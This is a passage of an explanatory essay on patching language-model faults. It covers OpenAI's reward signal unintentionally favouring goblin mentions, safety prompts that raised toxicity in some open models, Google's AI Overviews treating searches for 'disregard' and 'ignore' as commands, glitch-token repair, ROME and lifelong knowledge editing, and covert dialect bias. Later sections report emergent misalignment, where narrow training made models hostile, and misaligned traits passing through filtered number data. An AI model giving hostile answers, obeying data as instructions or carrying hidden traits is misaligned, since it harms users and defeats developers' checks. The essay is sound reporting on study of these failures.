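OpenAI staff then compared answers the model had written for the same task during training, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher, so OpenAI had been rewarding mentions of these creatures without realising it.

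This reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples for later training. Each round of training would then make goblins a little more common. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

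In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where the fault was most visible, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less. But the fault persisted in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

The systemic fix was to remove the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filter creature words out of the training data. It came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Retraining a large model just to stop it mentioning goblins would be hard to justify, so the instruction in Codex is a stopgap until a successor trained without the fault can replace GPT-5.5.

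An instruction suits this fault better than a filter would. Someone programming a game about goblins needs the word, and a model can often tell when an animal is relevant, whereas a simple filter would block every mention. The instruction is still much broader than the fault, since it covers every animal, including frogs, which weren't part of the problem. OpenAI didn't report how many mentions of goblins the instruction prevented or whether it had side effects.

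OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, though, so anyone with Codex can switch this patch off and see what changes. Researchers who audit autocomplete have to guess at removals when they see blank results.

### One safety prompt, seven models

Leidinger and Rogers ran that kind of comparison in their 2024 paper on stereotypes. They gave seven models that anyone could download unfinished questions about 171 groups of people, such as "Why are older women" and "What should Muslims". Each model produced 4,176 short completions. They then repeated the test with a safety prompt in front of every question, using the prompt that the French company Mistral supplies with its own model for all seven.

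One program counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry". Another, trained to recognise implied hatred as well as open insults, counted the toxic completions among the rest:

| Model | Refusals without the prompt | Refusals with it | Toxic without the prompt | Toxic with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% | 98.7% | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 62.0% | 45.2% | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% | 26.6% | 1 | 8 |
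| Zephyr | 18.3% | 15.6% | 6 | 7 |
| Sailor | 8.4% | 9.5% | 12 | 60 |
| Starling | 7.0% | 24.3% | 0 | 1 |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 162 | 222 |

The paper reports that toxic responses fell for every model except Sailor and Falcon, but its figures show a fall only for Mistral, whose makers wrote the prompt. Three of the others rose by a single response, which is not a meaningful change when models choose words with some randomness. Sailor's count rose fivefold and Falcon's by more than a third, increases too large to be due to chance. The total across all seven models rose from 188 to 303.

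The prompt did lead five of the seven models to portray the group more favourably on average, as rated by a third program. Sailor and Falcon again got worse. Nobody could have told from reading the prompt which models it would improve and which it would make worse.

Falcon's developers had not trained it on the layout that most chatbots use to separate instructions, the user's words and the reply, which may explain some of its trouble. When Leidinger and Rogers removed this layout for all the models, adding the safety prompt raised the number of toxic completions for six of them, and the total rose from 929 to 1,211. Mistral was again the exception. A model treats a system prompt as an instruction only because it was trained to. Without that training, the prompt is more text to continue, and a warning against hateful content may make hateful words more likely.

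Falcon also sometimes produced an insult and then an apology. It completed "Why do Black women" with "are so angry?", followed by a statement that it couldn't respond to the prompt. A company that judged its safety prompt by counting apologies would score that response as a success. Refusals are also hard to count, and the researchers' two methods agreed on only 77 percent of responses.

Some of the gaps resembled those in search engines. Several models consistently refused questions containing the word "gay" but seldom refused those about bisexual or asexual people. None of the completions about Jews counted as toxic, while stereotypes about Muslims persisted, much the same gap that Google's autocomplete removals left in 2016. But the categories ranked differently by toxicity than in search engines. Questions about ethnic groups produced the most toxic completions from the models, whereas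 search engines moderate ethnicity heavily.

All seven models date from early 2024 or before and are small, with 7 to 14 billion weights. Newer models follow instructions much more reliably, so these counts are a poor guide to what a safety prompt would do today. The counts are still a good reason to retest a prompt on each new model, since a prompt that helps one model may do nothing for its successor.

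### How Google corrected "disregard" and "ignore"

The layout that separates instructions from other text still sometimes fails in current systems, as AI Overviews' replies to searches for "disregard" and "ignore" showed in May 2026. A search for "skip" produced a similar reply, which suggested that the user's message was a test or a typo.

Google first responded with a patch that stopped overviews from appearing for "disregard" on Friday 22 May, the day the fault became news. People who searched for the word then got news stories about the fault, according to The Logical Indian. A report carried by TechYes (2026) found that "ignore" and "skip" were still producing broken overviews that afternoon.

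Switching off the overview did no harm, since the dictionary definition was already on the page, where MacRumors had found it below a large blank space. But the removal covered only the word in the headlines and missed others with the same problem, much as Google's patch for liver tests missed the abbreviation "lft".

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the cause in a podcast interview a month later. Google had been extending its definitions to many more words in more languages. PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers* quotes her on what happened with "ignore": "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition". She said that when something like this happens, Google puts together a team, which first works out whether the cause is a bug or a wider quality problem. The team had found and fixed this bug.

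Reid didn't describe the fix. Engineers might have marked the user's query more clearly as something to explain rather than obey, which would be a systemic fix. Or they might have taken some words off the new list of definitions, in which case the model would still mishandle any similar query that reached it. The flirtatious reply to "you mean a lot to me" three weeks later favours the second explanation, or at least suggests the first repairs were narrow.

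This fault also shows a weakness of system prompts. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as one long text and has to work out which parts to follow. If it can treat a search as a command, it may also fail to follow a real instruction. Developers can train a model to tell the two apart more reliably, but they can't guarantee that it will by adding another sentence to the prompt.

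### GlitchPatch

A model can be corrected from outside with a guarantee that most inputs stay exactly as they were. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for glitch tokens, which are tokens in a model's fixed vocabulary that the model handles badly. In some models, "fortawesome" is a single token. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, a model correctly described a library of website icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts.

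To find glitch tokens, the researchers asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch if it failed any of the three tests. Between 12 and 20 percent of each vocabulary failed this strict standard.

The obvious repair is to stop the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, from producing glitch tokens. A tokenizer starts with small pieces of text and joins neighbouring ones according to a list of rules. If engineers delete the rule that makes a glitch token, the model receives the smaller pieces instead.

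Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the glitch tokens, which made things worse. On one version of the model Llama, this repaired 37 percent of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10 percent of the normal ones. Because there were far more normal tokens, that meant about 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new faults. The tokenizer's rules build long tokens out of shorter ones, so deleting a bad token can destroy a good one. On another model, removing the glitch token "rastructure" left the tokenizer unable to build "Infrastructure", and the model then failed the tests on that ordinary word.

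GlitchPatch uses a small program that runs after the tokenizer and compares the resulting tokens with a table of known glitch tokens. If the program finds one, it replaces that token with several others that spell exactly the same text. The tokenizer's rules, the user's words and the model's weights don't change.

Preparing the table takes more effort, because the best way to split a token varies. For each glitch token, the program lists the possible splits into normal tokens, ranks them with a quick estimate and tries the best eight in full questions. A split has to pass three basic tests to stay in the running. The program then scores it on 12 more questions:

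Score = (questions fixed ÷ 12) − 2 × (questions broken ÷ questions passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added ÷ 8)

Because of the 2 in the formula, breaking a question counts for more than fixing one. Suppose the model passed 6 of the 12 questions with the original token. A split into three tokens adds two, and if it fixes 5 questions but breaks 1, its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08. This split would qualify, because the program requires a score above 0.05. If it fixed only 4, the score would be slightly below zero and the program would keep the original token. The highest-scoring split goes into the table only if it also passes four final questions that weren't used to choose it.

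On average across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens and cut the share of faulty tokens in the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. The best of three methods that work inside the model repaired 70.7 percent. No normal token got worse under GlitchPatch, because text without a listed token reaches the model unchanged.

The repair is less complete in practical use. The researchers tested a sample of glitch tokens from five of the models on tasks such as answering a question about a product name or copying it exactly. The repair raised accuracy from 45 to 68 percent. Some glitch tokens also can't be split at all, including 5 percent of those in the Qwen model that the researchers examined most closely.

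OpenAI's filter on names also leaves a conversation unchanged if it never produces "David Mayer" or another listed name. If a listed name does appear, the filter ends the conversation, whereas GlitchPatch substitutes a better input for a glitch token. Nearly everything GlitchPatch changes needed changing, because the glitch token is itself the source of the fault. Most sentences about a David Mayer, however, are harmless. The name was a convenient stand-in for a false accusation, because no exact string of characters identifies the accusation itself.

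System prompts have no trigger, so they apply to every conversation. OpenAI's instruction about goblins is there even when the model wasn't about to mention one, and Google's tuning of Gemini's pictures affected people who had asked for a Viking. A developer could have a separate program detect relevant conversations and add an instruction only to those, which would keep side effects out of the rest. But the program would have to recognise flattery or a stereotype from its meaning, and it would miss some cases and wrongly flag others, as search companies' autocomplete classifiers do.

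Even an exact trigger can go out of date when the model changes. Tang and colleagues warn that their table fits only one tokenizer and one version of a model, whereas a search company's block list of whole queries keeps working when the company updates its classifier. Fine-tuning can change which tokens fail and which splits help, so the developer has to rebuild the table. For the models they tested, building it took about 20 minutes to two hours on eight powerful chips.

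## Patching a language model by changing its weights

A filter or system prompt leaves the fault in the model, so the fault comes back whenever somebody runs the model without that filter or prompt. A change to the weights applies in every product that uses the corrected model.

Finding what to change is the hard part, because a language model has no list of stored answers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of weights, and it uses the same tables for every word of every conversation. Changing a weight to correct one answer therefore also changes the arithmetic behind many others, if only slightly.

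### How ROME changes one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Then they added noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and restored the original numbers at one point in the network at a time. Restoring them in the last layers made the right answer more likely, as they expected, but so did restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the name. At one middle layer, this recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points of probability that the noise had removed.

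They concluded that part of each middle layer works like a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value is the information the layer returns about it. The layer gets the value by multiplying the key by its weights, W. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that one key, k, returns a new value, v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

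The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. The rest of the formula determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the values for other keys. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia.

The simplest version leaves C out. If k is (1, 0), a key of (0.8, 0.6) then receives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6, or 0.8, of the change. Suppose a company has moved its headquarters, and the layer returns a single score that makes the model name the old city if it is negative and the new city if it is positive. The weights are −4 and −2, and the edit has to raise the score for the company's key from −4 to 1:

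| Question | Key | Score before | Score after | City the model names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | (1, 0) | −4 | 1 | New, as intended |
| The same question reworded | (0.8, 0.6) | −4.4 | −0.4 | Old, so the edit missed it |
| Another company, still in the old city | (0.8, −0.6) | −2 | 2 | New, which is now wrong |

The last two questions each receive 80 percent of the change, which is too little to correct the answer to the reworded question but more than enough to spoil the answer about the other company.

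C can help. If the other company's key appears nine times in the sample text, and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) appear once each, the full formula applies only 19 percent of the change to that company and 141 percent to the rewording, so both answers are right. But C reduces the change for common keys, whether or not they belong to unrelated facts. If the rewording had been the common one, the formula would have applied less of the correction to it and made the other company's answer worse.

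ROME reduces the problem with rewordings by taking the key from the last token of the subject's name, which stays the same in most ways of asking. Meng and colleagues tested it with false statements that the model had no reason to believe already, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, and whether neighbouring subjects kept their true answers:

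| Correction to GPT-2 XL | New answer wins | New answer wins after rewording | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limits on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits made by unlimited fine-tuning spread too far, and those made by limited fine-tuning did not spread far enough, as in the example with two companies. ROME did well on both counts. It also left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged after the edit to Curie, while another editor, MEND, made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist. But the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, a falsehood that was not part of the edit.

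Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits only one fact at a time. Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark, so the editor has to correct that separately.

### What should follow from an edited fact

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to say that the musician Prince has a new brother, it should also name Prince as that man's brother, and it should still name Prince's mother correctly. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of test questions of this kind for *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Some tested logical consequences, and others combined the new fact with another one, for example by asking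 for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). They also tested whether the edit held when a question used Prince's full name, and whether the model still listed his real sister.

The test was fairly easy because it counted only edits that had worked and left out questions that depended on facts the model didn't know. Even so, ROME, MEND and MEMIT (a version of ROME for many facts at once) averaged between 38 and 66 percent. When questions used another name for the same subject, the edited models got at least 86.8 percent right in every setting. Questions about the logical consequences of an edit were much harder, especially for famous subjects, which have more facts connected to them. After editing with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8 percent of these questions right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

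The edits also damaged facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. GPT-2 kept only 34 to 39 percent of them, depending on the method. Part of the reason is probably that ROME's key represents the subject rather than the question. When asked about Prince's mother, the model looks up nearly the same key as when asked about his siblings, so it retrieves the altered value.

Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing the weights. Before each question, they stated the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and on LLaMA this scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME. But a developer can't put every correction before every question, so a program has to pick the relevant ones, and it could miss a reworded question just as a block list does.

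### Published scores and ordinary use

Earlier studies had reported success rates of around 96 percent for editing methods. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six of these methods on ordinary quiz questions that the model Llama-2 had got wrong, making each edit separately on a fresh copy. The edited models answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly on average. Accuracy was 58.5 percent with ROME and 1.2 percent with a method called GRACE.

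The questions were slightly harder than the usual ones, but most of the gap came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. Many had used teacher forcing, which replaces each wrong word in the model's answer with the correct one before the model predicts the next, so one mistake can't lead to another. Earlier tests also cut the model off as soon as its answer was as long as the correct one.

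The second shortcut hid what a model wrote after the correct answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In one comparison on Llama-3, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent when Yang and colleagues let the model stop by itself, and a fine-tuning method's score fell from 100 to 20.2 percent. The lower scores are the relevant ones because users see the whole answer.

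Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row on the same model, as a company dealing with complaints might. The model still answered 40.5 percent of the edited questions correctly with fine-tuning, but an average of 9.3 percent with the other methods. When the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially, then deteriorated sharply as later edits damaged earlier ones.

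### Thousands of edits in a row

A rough calculation shows why edits that are harmless one at a time can together ruin a model. Suppose each key is a list of 6,400 numbers and unrelated keys point in random directions. Two of them typically overlap by about 1/√6,400, or 1/80, so an unrelated question receives only about 1 percent of the change from one edit. But over 10,000 edits, these small changes add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √10,000 × 1/80, or 1.25 times the full change from a single edit. Real keys aren't random, and keys for related subjects overlap far more.

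*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) adds that repeated edits distort the strongest directions in a model's weight tables, which its general abilities depend on. It proposes filtering out the part of each edit that would disturb those directions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, avoid the build-up differently. Their method keeps a running record of all the keys it has edited and calculates each new change so that the weights end up where they would be if someone had made all the edits together. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the weights can then grow only by a fixed amount. With methods that ignore earlier edits, the weights can keep growing in proportion to the number of edits. The method held up through 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two standard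 collections of facts:

| Facts and number of edits | Edited question right | Rewording right | Unrelated answer unchanged | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all three editing measures, but the scores for unrelated answers are hard to reconcile with that. The scores start at 1,000 edits, so they don't show how much of the problem the editing caused. But a developer who looked only at the general knowledge test would have thought the model almost unharmed, which makes that test a poor warning of the problem.

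Editors also did much worse on rewordings in CounterFact than in zsRE, so an editor's measured coverage depends heavily on who writes the test. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, used a third collection and let the model write its answers freely. Their method trains the model on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and some examples of generally good answers, so that it doesn't overfit to the latest correction. After about 3,000 edits, Llama-3.1-8B got 83 percent of the edited facts right and 80 percent of the rewordings. With AlphaEdit, the best of the older methods they tried, it got 60 and 51 percent. But when a question required combining an edited fact with others, the new method was right only 18.4 percent of the time. Although that is more than double AlphaEdit's score, the edited model still mostly misses the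 kind of consequences that Cohen and colleagues tested for in 2023.

Other researchers have made even more edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), a form of fine-tuning stayed near-perfectly successful through 100,000 edits, and the model kept its general abilities. Models edited with two rival methods lost much of their ability after 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the editing methods that stay stable over many edits all rescale their updates using running statistics from earlier ones. Without this rescaling, the model collapses immediately. The rescaling can even make early edits help later ones succeed.

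The method in *HoReN* (2026) comes closest to a search company's block list. It stores each edit as a separate entry and uses the direction of an input's key to decide whether an entry applies, so a new entry doesn't disturb the old ones. After 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, it still scored above 89 percent on edited questions, rewordings and unrelated questions. AlphaEdit's overall score fell from 0.82 to 0.10 between 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

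So the collapse after 1,000 edits that Yang and colleagues found with most methods in 2025 can now be avoided. The separate entries are probably the safest choice for a long list of unrelated facts, such as who runs which company. But none of those three scores covers logical consequences, and an entry that applies only to similar keys seems unlikely to help with questions about other things the new fact implies.

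### Repairing models that write outdated code

Programmers use language models to write code that calls shared libraries, but a model trained before a library changes keeps writing code for the old version. For example, the Python function `wait_for` once accepted a setting called `loop`, and a model that still supplies it will produce code that fails. The same mistake then appears in every tool that uses the model.

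In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired such mistakes by changing a few neurons, the small units inside a layer. Their program, ASTRA, compares the model's predictions with a correct solution and finds each position where the model ranks a wrong token above the correct one or scores the two almost equally. It picks the neurons that most affect those predictions, then solves one set of equations to correct all the tokens together. Since each change also affects later layers, it checks the result and repeats the process up to ten times.

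ASTRA corrects all the tokens together. Correcting them one after another lowered the success rate by 34.2 percentage points, because each correction disturbed the others. ASTRA also fits the repair to four differently worded versions of the request, which gained 6.5 points over fitting it to just one.

They tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks by running the code that the repaired models wrote. To measure side effects, they repaired each model on one unrelated programming problem at a time and compared its output on 32 others with the original model's, using a standard score for how closely text matches a correct solution:

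| Model, with billions of weights | Python tasks solved, before and after | Rust tasks solved, before and after | Change in matching score on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5 (1) | 7.4% → 40.2% | 6.2% → 77.1% | −4.11% |
| OpenCoder (8) | 17.4% → 61.9% | 37.1% → 90.8% | −0.14% |
| OxCoder (9) | 20.3% → 47.3% | 32.5% → 82.8% | −2.03% |

On average, the repairs raised success from 20.1 to 66.7 percent and took 2.7 seconds each. The best of three rival methods reached 48.4 percent. The smallest model had the largest side effects. Gu and colleagues point out that the same repair alters a larger share of a small model's neurons, nearly 1 percent compared with half a percent or less in the large ones. But size doesn't fully explain the side effects, because OxCoder lost much more than OpenCoder despite being slightly larger.

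The repairs also worked when the request was worded differently, so the models had not merely memorised its wording. The researchers replaced the usual test request with a terse specification unlike any of the four versions used for the repair. On a third of the tasks, the unrepaired models' average fell from 17.4 to 13.6 percent, but the repaired models' average rose from 64.7 to 70.9 percent.

Gu and colleagues compare such a repair to a hotfix, a small correction that software companies issue between full releases. Engineers can store the repair separately, review it and undo it. But the researchers started from the original weights for every task, so they didn't test what happens when a model carries hundreds of these repairs at once. The experience with edited facts is a good reason to test that before relying on these repairs.

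### When narrow training changes everything else

ASTRA's side effects were mostly small losses of quality, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection to the training examples. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions on other subjects. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this and later work.

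The affected models could still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a developer who tested only refusals might not have noticed the problem. Other researchers produced the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. A single rank-one adapter, a small add-on to one weight table with the same mathematical form as a ROME edit, was enough. A small, simple change can therefore have very wide effects, depending on which direction in the table it affects and how many other inputs use that direction.

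*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The activity had shifted in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This resembles the example of the two companies, where an unrelated key received 0.8 of the change. The misalignment was worse on some questions than on others, and the original model's activity on a question partly predicted how badly the trained model would answer it. If this result holds up, developers could use the original model's activity to choose which questions to test after a correction.

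Removing the suspicious examples from the training data may not prevent the problem. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. They used a block list to remove every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, so the block list had not removed everything that carried the trait.

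These experiments don't show that ordinary corrections make models hostile, because they trained models on bad examples, and a company responding to a complaint would normally use good ones. But even well-intentioned training can have effects beyond its target. OpenAI never meant to encourage goblins, either in the Nerdy personality or outside it. Researchers are now looking for training methods that penalise changes in the model's other behaviour while it learns the narrow task.

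### Open and covert racial bias

A correction can also spread less widely than it seems to. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, partly to stop the models from saying offensive things. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removed racial stereotypes or only their open expression.

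The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. A model might read a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which is African American English, or the same tweet in standard American English. It then had to predict what the speaker was like, from a prompt that didn't mention race. They tested 12 versions of five models, using 2,019 such pairs and other tweets that didn't match in meaning.

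When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations, such as "brilliant", but for speakers of African American English they gave only negative ones, such as "lazy". Across the models, these hidden associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from Americans since they began asking in 1933.

To see what the feedback training had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that hadn't had it. They rated the adjectives from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive:

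| Stereotypes | GPT-3, without feedback training | GPT-3.5, with it |
|---|---|---|
| About African Americans, when the question names them | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| About speakers of the dialect, when it doesn't | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the open stereotypes is large, and the improvement in the hidden ones is small enough to be chance. The two models probably differed in other ways too. Each average comes from only nine prompts, so the test could have missed a modest improvement in the hidden stereotypes, but it clearly didn't find one as large as the improvement in the open stereotypes.

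The difference could affect decisions. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The authors suggest that the people who prepare feedback data know about open racism and include examples of it, but leave out examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

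All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not fit current models, but the lesson about testing still applies. A developer who had checked the correction by asking about African Americans directly would have thought it had worked, much as anyone checking Google's image results for "CEO" would have missed the men in the results for "CEO United States".

### Where the comparison with search fails

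When a search company blocks one autocomplete suggestion, staff know without testing that suggestions for unrelated searches will stay the same. They only need to check how many rewordings the block has missed. After changing a model's weights, developers also have to look for damage in answers they didn't mean to change, and they can't test them all. If the change spoils one unrelated answer in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 unrelated answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one spoiled answer.

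A weight change is a poor choice for an urgent complaint about a single output, because a filter can stop that output sooner and with more predictable effects. Separate entries like those in *HoReN* could narrow the gap if they keep unrelated answers as stable in everyday use as they did in the tests.

But weight changes, unlike a block list, can also correct cases that nobody thought of. ASTRA's repairs worked for a style of request that nobody had included, and feedback training improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans without a list of every possible insult. Developers can encourage this by training on varied examples, including some where the right answer is to leave things as they are. For dialect, that would mean showing the model pairs of sentences that differ only in dialect and rewarding it for judging both speakers the same way.
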